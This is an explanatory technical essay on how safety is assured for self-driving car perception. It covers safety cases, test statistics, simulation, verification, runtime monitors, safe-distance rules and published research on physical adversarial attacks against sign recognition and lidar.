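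Two other documents deal with the whole automated vehicle.

| Document | Edition and status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018; international standard | Hazards from faults in electronics and software |
| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022; international standard | Hazards from functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024; publicly available specification | AI systems and models in road vehicles |
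| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025; technical specification | Entire automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4 |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023; US standard | Safety cases for complete autonomous products |

According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, ISO/TS 5083 brings the ISO documents together and extends ISO 26262 to cars without a supervising driver. UL 4600 is the only one of the five built entirely around the safety case. It lists topics and pitfalls that the case has to address, from sensing to maintenance, and calls for an independent assessment, but developers choose their own methods. A company could use AMLAS for its detector and then check the safety case for the whole car against UL 4600 to find gaps. None of these documents sets a limit on how many pedestrians a detector may miss.

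### SMIRK, a case that anyone can read

A Swedish team of researchers and engineers has applied AMLAS in full and published the resulting safety case with its software and data. The system, SMIRK, brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe it as a Level 1 driver-assistance function and warn against using it in a real vehicle. They also restricted it to a narrow ODD, with speeds of up to 70 km/h on a marked single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

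The team identified two hazards. Missing a pedestrian could well be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Braking for something that is not a pedestrian, or "ghost braking", can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The team therefore set a much stricter limit on false positives. The detector may miss pedestrians in up to 7% of images within 50 metres, but it may produce no more than one false positive per thousand images within 80 metres. This reasoning would not hold for a driverless car, because there would be no driver to brake when the detector missed a pedestrian.

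All the data came from the simulator. The team took eight human figures from its catalogue and ran 616 scenarios with each, varying speed, direction and distance. It also sent five plain shapes (a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder) across the road to represent objects for which SMIRK should not brake. Three of the figures and the cylinder went into the development data. The verification set held 208,884 images of a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids. Engineers who had not worked on the model ran the tests.

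A radar reports any object that the car would hit within four seconds. A version of the YOLO network with about 7.5 million parameters then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a guard against out-of-distribution inputs checks whether the image resembles the training data. The guard is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests unfamiliar content. Once the guard rejects an object, the object stays rejected and SMIRK does not brake for it. The team switched the guard off for objects nearer than 10 metres because it proved unreliable at close range.

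These are the results on the verification set:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as first written, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

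Without the guard, the detector produced 330 false positives, which was too many. The guard cut them to 23 and rejected every cube and pyramid. Some of the 330 were real children in badly drawn boxes, and braking for them would be right. They counted as false positives because a detection counts as correct only if the predicted and true boxes share at least half of the area they cover together.

The guard also raised misses within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972, and all the additional misses were within 50 metres. Borg and colleagues break the results down by type of pedestrian, and more than nine in ten of the additional misses were of adult men, for whom misses rose from 54 to 2,600. The only man in the verification set was the construction worker. No figure in the training data was dressed like him, so the guard may well have rejected him for looking unfamiliar. Borg and colleagues do not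 discuss this, and the total stays within the 7% limit.

The last row of the table has a discrepancy. The team's original requirement allowed SMIRK to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the paper's results use a 3% limit without explaining the change. SMIRK scored 2.3% with the guard on, so Borg and colleagues' conclusion that it met all its requirements holds only under the 3% limit.

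The team also tested the complete system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them, including the four with the construction worker, and it never braked for a plain shape. Two scenarios ended in a collision but still counted as passes, because the test required only that braking begin. In one of these, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had hardly slowed from 58 km/h when it hit the pedestrian.

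Borg and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The simulator contains only what somebody has scripted, so the network's data had very little variety in things other than pedestrians. Every human figure had the same radar signature. The detector did worse on pedestrians cut off by the edge of the image. The team did not systematically analyse how the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle, and it left out deliberate attacks. Even so, the case for one pedestrian on an empty country road took 34 documents and other items of evidence.

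### Arguing for what one already believes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. In her view, engineers make systems safer by searching for ways the systems can cause harm, and asking engineers to argue for safety leads them to look for evidence of safety instead.

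In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft already had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Those involved had assumed that an aircraft with about thirty years of service was safe anyway, and they treated the exercise as paperwork. Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases, but wanted them shorter, easier to read and renamed "risk cases".

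*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* observes that engineers sometimes draw up GSN diagrams to document decisions they have already made. Developers of a network that scores 99% on its tests face much the same temptation.

Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is meant to make the search for faults part of the safety case. Its distinctive element is the defeater, an explicit doubt about a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. The developers must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The framework also limits arguments to five kinds of step: making a claim more concrete, substituting an equivalent claim, splitting a claim into parts, calculating, and bringing in evidence. Side claims justify the steps. The aim is a case so thorough that no credible new information would overturn it.

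For example, a critic could attach the defeater "the guard rejects real people" to the claim that the guard makes SMIRK safer. The published figures support that doubt, so the team would have to retrain the guard, show that the misses do not delay braking, or state in the case that SMIRK is more likely to overlook a road worker. The critic could add a second defeater about the two different limits for missed sequences. Either defeater would have improved the case.

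But somebody has to think of the doubt first. The SMIRK team held two formal inspections of the requirements and data plans with reviewers from the participating organisations. This is more scrutiny than many projects get, but it took place before the verification results existed. A developer could also fill a case with weak doubts that are easy to answer. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, which builds on Assurance 2.0, lists confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the framework's unsolved problems. Assurance 2.0 therefore only partly meets Leveson's objection. It makes unanswered doubts visible, but critics with no stake in the answer are still needed to raise the awkward ones. A case that no new information could overturn also seems unachievable for a detector in city traffic, where developers expect to keep meeting situations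 they had not foreseen.

### Do safety cases work, and who can read them?

There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Leveson complained in 2011 that most publications about them gave opinions or explained how to write one, without data on whether they worked. Comparisons over time are hard to interpret. For example, Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, but moved offshore safety to a different regulator at about the same time, so researchers cannot use accident figures to isolate the effect of safety cases.

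Research on AMLAS has not filled the gap. Paterson and colleagues cite applications in medicine, cars and wildfire detection as some evidence that people can use the method, which is a much weaker claim than that it reduces harm. They also describe an encouraging example in which a team had applied AMLAS to software that helps diagnose prostate cancer, then revised its hazard analysis after clinical use revealed a hazard it had missed. The software could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue. A good incident review might have led to the same correction without a safety case.

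Outsiders can trace SMIRK's safety case down to individual code changes, and they can notice what happened to the construction worker only because the figures are public. Commercial developers publish much less. The truck developer Aurora released the framework of claims behind its safety case in 2021, and Waymo described its approach to building one in 2023. Both documents show the company's reasoning but leave out most of the test results it depends on. Some authorities can require a developer to hand over its safety case, but that does not make it public.

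Liability is one reason for the secrecy. Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners very reluctant to sign anything that might suggest responsibility for an accident, and they report that legal discussions can stall such projects. They eventually removed most traces of which partner had contributed what. A company with thousands of cars on the road has far more reason to keep its safety case confidential than the partners in a simulator project had. A regulator or hired assessor who reads the full case may gain real assurance from it, but the public has to rely on that reader's judgement.

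## Testing, verifying and monitoring learned components

A safety case for a pedestrian detector needs a limit on how often the detector may miss people, and evidence that the detector stays within that limit. The following example uses illustrative numbers, not taken from any law, standard or company, to show how much evidence this can take.

Suppose a developer will accept one fatal miss per 100 million miles, and the car has one pedestrian conflict per 100 miles, meaning an encounter in which it will hit somebody unless it brakes or steers away. The car then has a million conflicts in 100 million miles. If every miss in a conflict is fatal, the detector can miss at most one conflict in a million.

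### Three million conflicts without a miss

Nobody can observe the detector's true miss rate, p, directly. Testers can only put the detector through n conflicts and count the misses. If the conflicts are independent of one another, the chance of getting through all of them without a miss is (1 − p)^n. The testers want n to be large enough that a detector exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a perfect record. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

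n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(0.05) / p

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, a limit of one miss in a million conflicts requires about three million conflicts without a miss. At one conflict per 100 miles, the test car would have to drive 300 million miles to encounter that many. This is the best case, known as the zero-failure bound. A single miss raises the requirement to about 4.7 million conflicts, and strictly speaking, a retrained detector has to repeat the test from the beginning.

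The number of test conflicts needed depends on the assumptions. If only one miss in ten were fatal, the detector could miss one conflict in 100,000, and 300,000 conflicts without a miss would be enough. The conflict rate is also an estimate. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) accounts for this by combining a confidence limit on the probability that perception fails at an obstacle with another on the number of obstacles per kilometre. A developer with little data on one can partly make up for it with more data on the other.

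Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, applied the same bound to German roads. They started from at least 250 million kilometres of human driving per death caused by a driver, and required automated cars to be 10 to 100 times safer. Even with their most favourable assumptions, a direct test of camera perception would need 1.5 trillion labelled images. At five minutes an image and the German minimum wage, labelling them would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of the country's economic output in 2019. They acknowledge that several of the factors are guesses, but the total would have to be too high by a factor of many thousands for the test to be affordable. They conclude that developers need indirect evidence based on checked assumptions.

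### Why image scores do not give the number

Developers already test detectors on very large numbers of images, which gives a miss rate per image. Multiplying that rate across images gives the miss rate per conflict only if the misses are independent. A detector might miss pedestrians in 7% of images, the most that SMIRK's developers allowed at close range. At ten images a second, it has five chances to detect a person in half a second. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in all five images would be 0.07^5, or 1.7 in a million, which is almost low enough for the example.

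Successive images are nearly identical, so whatever causes a miss in one tends to cause a miss in the next. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a simulated car that turned a corner into low sun. Its detector, a version of YOLO, missed a nearby pedestrian in 12 images in a row. If errors were independent and each image had a 7% chance of a miss, that would happen about once in 70 trillion attempts. When testing, it is therefore more useful to count encounters than images, because a thousand images of one encounter are not much more informative than ten.

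Image scores also treat misses alike when their consequences differ. A detector loses as many points for missing a man on the far pavement as for missing a woman 15 metres ahead in the lane. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) reduced this problem by counting only road users within 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. Even within that area, a widely used lidar detector called CenterPoint missed at least one road user, or misplaced one by more than 3 metres, in 918 of 6,019 test frames (15%). Presumably most of these errors involve road users that the car was not about to hit, or that the detector picked up a moment later, but an assessor cannot tell how many from the 15% figure.

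The third difficulty is that test sets contain few rare cases. The recordings in that study came from nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five and a half hours of driving. In that time, an ordinary car averaging 20 mph would cover some 110 miles and meet about one conflict at the rate assumed above. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a model's error on its test set from its operational error, which can be higher because the model meets inputs on the road that the test set lacks.

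Developers should deliberately add difficult cases to the test set. But if half the test images show people in fog, the average result no longer estimates performance on the road. Estimating a failure rate per mile requires weighting each kind of case by how often it occurs, and nobody has good figures for the rarest kinds.

### Two detectors instead of one

Engineers in other industries often use redundancy to avoid impossible test programmes. If a car has two detectors that fail independently, and each misses one conflict in a thousand, both will miss the same conflict once in a million. Testers could show that each detector meets the one-in-a-thousand standard by running it through about 3,700 conflicts without a miss.

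The saving depends on the detectors' errors being independent. When two detectors have the same miss rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss is approximately p² + ρp. If p is one in a thousand and ρ is 0.6, that chance is about six in ten thousand, or about 600 times the one in a million assumed in the example.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured such correlations on handwritten letters and small photographs of animals and vehicles. Pairs of networks that shared training data had error correlations of 0.71 to 0.74, and changing the architecture made almost no difference. Training them on separate data lowered the correlation to 0.57 to 0.66, which is still far too high. These were small networks on toy problems. A camera and a radar may well fail more independently than two networks that look at the same picture, but a developer who claims this would have to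 show it. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes roughly as much data as the direct test that redundancy was supposed to replace.

### Covering the situations

Random driving rarely produces the dangerous cases, so testers can list them in advance and test each one. Scenario coverage applies to events on the road. A tester might vary which side a person steps out from, what hides them, how fast they move and how dark it is, and report what share of the combinations the tests included. Situation coverage similarly measures combinations of conditions around and inside the vehicle.

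*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 factors that can degrade the image from a car's camera, in five groups: manufacturing differences, ageing, use, environment and interaction with the rest of the car. Each factor has two or three states. A lens scratch, for instance, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. Combining the states within each group gives grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 cells. Each cell becomes a condition attached to a requirement. For example, the detector must find pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres away when the lens has a slight scratch and everything else is normal.

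That makes 252 cells, a manageable number. But no single cell combines a scratched lens, which belongs to the "use" grid, with a sensor saturated by bright light, which belongs to the "environment" grid, even though scratches cause the most trouble in direct sunlight. Multiplying the five grids together would cover every such combination but produce about 80 million cells. The framework is a proposal without test results, and its experts are hypothetical. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing which conditions to test first to future work.

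Coverage shows an assessor which conditions the testers covered. Even if every cell in the grid is ticked, with one test per cell, the detector could still fail one time in five in every cell. The grid also leaves out conditions nobody thought to list. For example, the list of camera faults on which this framework builds does not include reflections that create ghost objects. Empty cells are still useful to the assessor. If the grid includes wet roads at night and the developer has no tests there, the assessor can ask for them or insist that the ODD exclude those conditions.

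### When a simulated test counts

Developers use simulation because they cannot fill large test grids with real pedestrians. Bloomfield and colleagues describe four kinds of test that become more realistic and harder to control: a fully virtual world, real hardware with artificial inputs, a test track and the public road. In a virtual world, engineers can safely stage a collision, repeat it and inspect every signal. Public roads expose the car to real rain and unexpected events, but engineers can hardly repeat a test there.

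A simulation is credible for a particular purpose if its results match what the real car would have done. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, reports that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system, and that these results can also differ from reality. The survey distinguishes between using real data to build a simulated world and using it to check that world. For example, detailed scans of a city's streets can be used to build a virtual city, but they are not evidence that the virtual car brakes when the real one would.

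Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, made this comparison with a small model car on indoor tracks. They tested an end-to-end network trained on about 180,000 samples from real laps, and a modular system that located obstacles from lidar-like depth readings, without a learned detector, and planned a path around them. Each system had to stay on the track and avoid two obstacles. The researchers repeated the runs in pure simulation, with a real car that received simulated sensor data, and with a real car that had virtual objects added to its own sensor data.

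The table gives the number of runs that ended in a collision or off the track.

| System and course | Real car | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, mixed sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
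| Modular, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The simulator appeared perfect on the easy course. On the hard course, it predicted failure for a system that worked and success for one that failed half the time. Because these errors go in opposite directions, no correction factor can fix them.

To find the cause, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles instead of its own readings, and it completed all eight runs, both in reality and in simulation. The simulated car also travelled 30% further than the real one on the same throttle commands, but in these runs it was the unrealistically clean sensor data that hid the failures.

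The counts are so small that a split as uneven as four against none would turn up about 8% of the time even if the modular system failed at the same rate in simulation as in reality. A model car in a room is also very different from a taxi in traffic, and a commercial simulator may be much better than this one. The method is easier to apply elsewhere than the numbers. A developer who wants credit for simulated tests can run a sample of them on a real vehicle, including cases where the real vehicle fails, because agreement on easy cases proves very little. The developer can then check that the simulated failures happen in the same place and for the same reason.

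A simulator also has to run fast enough to keep up with real time. The one that Bloomfield and colleagues used for their golf cart could process only about 57 seconds of real-time data in a minute, so it fell further behind as a test went on. Its timing also varied between runs, and the team had to cut the simulated lidar to a 30-degree strip in front of the cart.

### Proofs around one picture

Testing checks inputs one at a time, while a mathematical proof can cover a whole set of them. The usual property to prove is local robustness. A network that correctly labels a photograph x "stop sign" is locally robust at x if it gives the same label to every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most a chosen small number ε.

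A verifier, the program that searches for such a proof, works with ranges instead of single values. For example, a tiny network might read the brightness of two pixels, a and b, and report a stop sign whenever 2a − b is positive. In the photograph a is 0.5 and b is 0.2, and each may vary by 0.1. The lowest possible result is then 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. Because this is still positive, the network will report a stop sign under every allowed change. In a real network the verifier computes such ranges through each layer, and they usually become too wide to prove the result either way. The verifier then splits the problem into smaller cases and checks each one, but the number of cases can grow very quickly.

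*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems on which research teams compared their verifiers. A verifier could prove that a network had a given property, find a counterexample or run out of time. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, because verifiers, like other programs, can have bugs.

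| Network in the competition | Parameters | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Turn advice from five numbers |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Classify tiny photographs |
| Traffic-sign networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Recognise 43 kinds of German sign |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Classify ordinary photographs |

The organisers set these network sizes, and a verifier may have failed on many of the questions about the larger networks. For VGG-16, some questions allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers were deliberately kept shallow and narrow to give verifiers a chance of succeeding, and they classify only about 60% of their test images correctly. The competition also included a version of YOLO, but with its main part replaced by a much smaller network and images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The property to verify was that at least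 one box would still identify the object after any permitted change. That property is closer to what a car needs, but the network is far from one that a car would use.

Verifiers may improve enough to handle larger networks, but their proofs would still cover only tiny changes to particular images. In the transformer problems, each of 3,072 colour values may move up or down by one step out of 255. This allows more than 10^900 different images, all of which a person would see as the same photograph. The proof doesn't cover any image in which the pedestrian has taken another step. Knowing that a detector is robust around a thousand photographs therefore doesn't establish how it will handle the next one from the road. Bloomfield and colleagues made this objection in their 2019 article, adding that the choice of ε is arbitrary and that a difference in pixel values is a poor measure of what people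 notice. These proofs are more relevant to adversarial inputs, where an attacker searches for tiny changes that have large effects.

A more general proof is possible for the aircraft network because its five inputs describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. Engineers can write a property that covers a whole range of encounters and use a verifier to check all of it. They can't do the same for "every pedestrian" because pedestrian detection lacks a complete specification. Some researchers put an image-generating network in front of the one they want to verify, and vary the generator's inputs, such as the distance to a vehicle, within set limits. The proof then covers every image that the generator can produce within those limits, but engineers still have to test whether those images include the people on a real street.

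### Monitors that watch the detector

If neither tests nor proofs can rule out a miss, the car might still detect one while driving. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a learned component and can limit or override it, for example by slowing the car or starting a minimal risk manoeuvre.

Monitoring a detector's own confidence works badly. Mohseni and colleagues point out that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence. A detector that misses a person may also produce no bounding box, leaving no score to check. Other methods run the network many times with random parts switched off and measure how much the answers vary. One such monitor for a steering network needed 128 runs for each estimate, which is too slow for most cars.

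TRIM, the monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues built, uses signals from inside the detector, CenterPoint. For each lidar frame that CenterPoint processes, TRIM records five simple statistics, such as the average and the maximum, for each of several hundred internal channels. A small network uses these statistics from four successive frames, covering a second and a half, to estimate the probability that CenterPoint has just missed something. The researchers trained it on 560 nuScenes scenes and tested it on 150 others.

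The threshold for raising an alarm can be strict or lenient. The false-alarm rate in the table is the share of error-free frames that set off an alarm. The last column follows from the number of frames with and without errors in the test set.

| Error frames caught | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
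| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

A monitor that raised alarms at random would be right 15% of the time, because 15% of frames contain an error. At the setting that catches 95% of errors, only slightly more than 15% of TRIM's alarms are correct, and a car that braked at every alarm would brake almost constantly. An alarm based on the detector's confidence did worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes contain both more missed objects and more objects detected with high confidence. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a lightweight supporting signal and do not claim that it can assure safety by itself. It could, for example, help engineers choose which recordings to inspect.

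Yang and Wang report much better figures for a monitor that checks a written rule. The rule requires the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They tested the monitor with a YOLO detector in the CARLA simulator. The detector broke the rule in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios, which had rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

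The two monitors did different jobs on different data, so their figures are not comparable. Yang and Wang counted a failure when the detector broke nearly the same rule that the monitor enforces, so a high catch rate was expected. The monitor missed two failures, and in both the detector labelled a pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. A monitor that uses only the detector's output can flag a missing person if the detector reported that person earlier, as in the low-sun case. It cannot flag a woman who steps out from between two vans if the detector never reports her, because it has no earlier detection to compare.

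Researchers usually test out-of-distribution detectors, such as the guard in SMIRK, by withholding some kinds of object from training. *ALOOD* (2026) uses a version of nuScenes that treats nine classes as unknown. The standard score is the share of unfamiliar objects that the detector wrongly accepts when it is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. This allows a fair comparison between methods, but people had already recognised and labelled the nine "unknown" classes, whereas engineers worry most about objects that nobody has labelled.

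How quickly a monitor detects a problem matters as much as how accurately it does so. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a monitor for the component that forecasts where other road users will go. The monitor adds up small signs of trouble and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. When the researchers gave it exact information about how the forecasts would go wrong, it raised the alarm after 8.2 time steps on average. Without that information, it took 12.4 steps, and its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a bad case above a good one, fell from 0.95 to 0.895. If a step lasted a tenth of a second, a car at 40 km/h would travel nearly 5 metres further during the extra delay. The rate of false alarms stayed stable, which is encouraging because on the road nobody knows beforehand what will go wrong.

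### A formula for safe distance

Decisions are easier to check than perception, at least once the car knows where everything is. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that engineers at the Israeli company Mobileye published in 2017, defines safe behaviour in formulas. One of them gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the vehicle ahead of it in the same lane:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

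Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's. The rear car takes a response time ρ to start braking and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

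Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The terms are 10, 0.25, 55.1 and 25 metres, and the last is subtracted, so the rear car must stay at least 40.4 metres behind. RSS has further rules for sideways gaps, right of way and places with poor visibility.

Engineers can program a safe-distance formula in a few lines of conventional code, review it under ISO 26262 and prove that it prevents rear-end collisions if its assumptions hold. It can also check a learned planner by rejecting any plan that would make the gap too small. But its assumptions can fail. On ice, the rear car may not be able to brake at 4 m/s², and a front car that hits a stationary lorry stops far faster than braking alone could stop it. Someone also has to choose the formula's values, and cautious choices produce longer gaps.

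The most important assumption here is that perception supplies correct numbers. If the front car is actually travelling at 15 metres per second and the detector reports 20, the formula still gives 40.4 metres when the safe gap is 51.3. If slow detection raises the response time from half a second to one second, the safe gap becomes 56.5 metres. If the detector misses the front car, the formula has no input for it, and the self-driving car may hit it while obeying every rule.

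*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) treats perception as the main remaining source of error once rules such as RSS protect the planner. It calculates from public traffic recordings that, for a car to go longer between collisions than a human driver, its perception can make at most one error per 100,000 hours. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating this would take about 300,000 hours without an error, or 34 years of continuous driving. A thousand cars could do it in under two weeks. But the software's log would not show the people it failed to detect, so someone would also have to establish what was on the road during all those hours.

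## Experiments that attack perception systems

Even 300,000 hours of driving without a perception error would be weak evidence about how a perception system performs under attack. The zero-failure bound assumes that the conflicts in the test resemble those the car will meet later. An attacker breaks that assumption by searching for a rare input that fools the detector and then presenting it to the car. If a detector misses one pedestrian conflict in a million, the limit used in the earlier example, and attackers interfere with one conflict in 100,000 and always succeed, the miss rate rises to about eleven in a million. Developers can't estimate the rate of attacks from past driving, because it may be zero for years and then jump when somebody publishes a working method. Security therefore needs its own evidence, and much of it comes from researchers who attack perception systems.

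An adversarial input is an object, signal or image that an attacker designs to make a learned component err. A hiding attack stops a detector from reporting something real, and an appearing attack makes it report something that isn't there. Attackers who know a network's weights can work out directly which changes will mislead it. Carmakers keep their networks secret, so an outsider usually has to design the attack on a similar public network and hope it also works on the one in the car.

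### Stickers on a stop sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt et al., 2017) showed that black and white stickers on a real stop sign could make a neural network classify it as a speed limit sign. The network output this label, which the researchers had chosen as their target, in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. A proof that covers only tiny changes to each pixel would not have ruled out this attack, because stickers change some pixels completely.

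But this network was a classifier, which only names what is in a picture, while a car's detector also has to find the sign in a street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply published the same year, found that the best detectors of the time resisted the stickers, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) accepts that finding. Other researchers soon built attacks that did work on detectors, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled the perception system of one commercial car in real driving.

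Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars, all recent models from best-selling brands in the United States. They rebuilt three published hiding attacks, designing each on two public detectors. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph signs (one could read both), which gave 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign. For each combination, they drove towards the altered sign three times at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunshine. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when a driver would have needed it.

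| Attack | Success on unfamiliar networks, as first published | Combinations that worked on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018), the method of Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successes were against the same car, which missed the altered stop sign in all three runs but still read the altered speed limit signs. Published transfer rates between academic networks were a poor guide to results on the road. The attack with the best published record failed on every car, and RP2, which had the worst record, worked perfectly on one.

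With only three runs per combination, an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three about one time in 16, so some of the 28 apparent failures may be partial successes. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands. The tested cars were also ordinary ones with driver assistance, whereas a driverless taxi may have a map of stop sign locations.

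Wang and colleagues told the manufacturer about the weakness and agreed with the companies not to reveal which car was which. They name five models, one of which they didn't test. Owners of those models therefore can't tell from the study whether their car has the weakness.

### Why a car's memory matters

Wang and colleagues showed each of the four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, and behaved as if it were still there.

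If a car remembers the signs it detects, an attack that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the car might otherwise detect it. Suppose there are ten such moments, all independent, and the attack works at each with a probability of 0.9. It then hides the sign on 0.9^10, or 35%, of approaches. An attack that makes a fake sign appear has to work only once, so even with a probability of 0.1 at each moment, it succeeds on 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, of approaches. Memory therefore protects the car against hidden signs but makes it more vulnerable to fake ones. Successive images are alike, so the real gap between the two kinds of attack will be smaller than in this example, but it can still be large. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory in their calculations, some hiding attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge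 of the network.

But memory cannot explain all the results on the four cars. The only car without memory resisted every attack, and the car that missed the stop sign had it. Differences between the networks may matter just as much. The low speed probably helped the cars too. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so each car had about five times as long to get one good view of the sign.

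Tracking gives weaker protection of the same kind, since a tracker typically keeps an object for up to three seconds after the detector loses it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) argues that researchers should therefore measure results such as collisions, with tracking, planning and control all running, rather than count the frames where detection fails. It identifies weaknesses in earlier attacks that limited their effect on the whole system, and presents SysAdv, an attack designed to affect it. A developer who cites the tracker as a defence should test the car against attacks that account for it.

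### Lasers aimed at lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing its own laser pulses, so an attacker who shines another laser at the sensor can add points where there is nothing or erase a real object's points. In earlier experiments the sensor stood still or moved at no more than 5 km/h, so it remained unclear whether anyone could do this to a car in traffic.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) attacked a car travelling at 60 km/h, starting from 110 metres away. They erased objects with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres away, which they give as its braking distance. A car that needed the full 20 metres to brake and took half a second to react would hit the object at nearly 40 km/h.

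In a separate test, a car controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed into a mock-up of a parked car that the attack had erased. The crash shows that an attack on a sensor can change how a whole vehicle moves. But Sato and colleagues ran that test at 5 km/h to avoid damage, on a private road at night. Together, the two results make a high-speed crash plausible for a car that relies on lidar, but the researchers did not make a self-driving car crash at 60 km/h.

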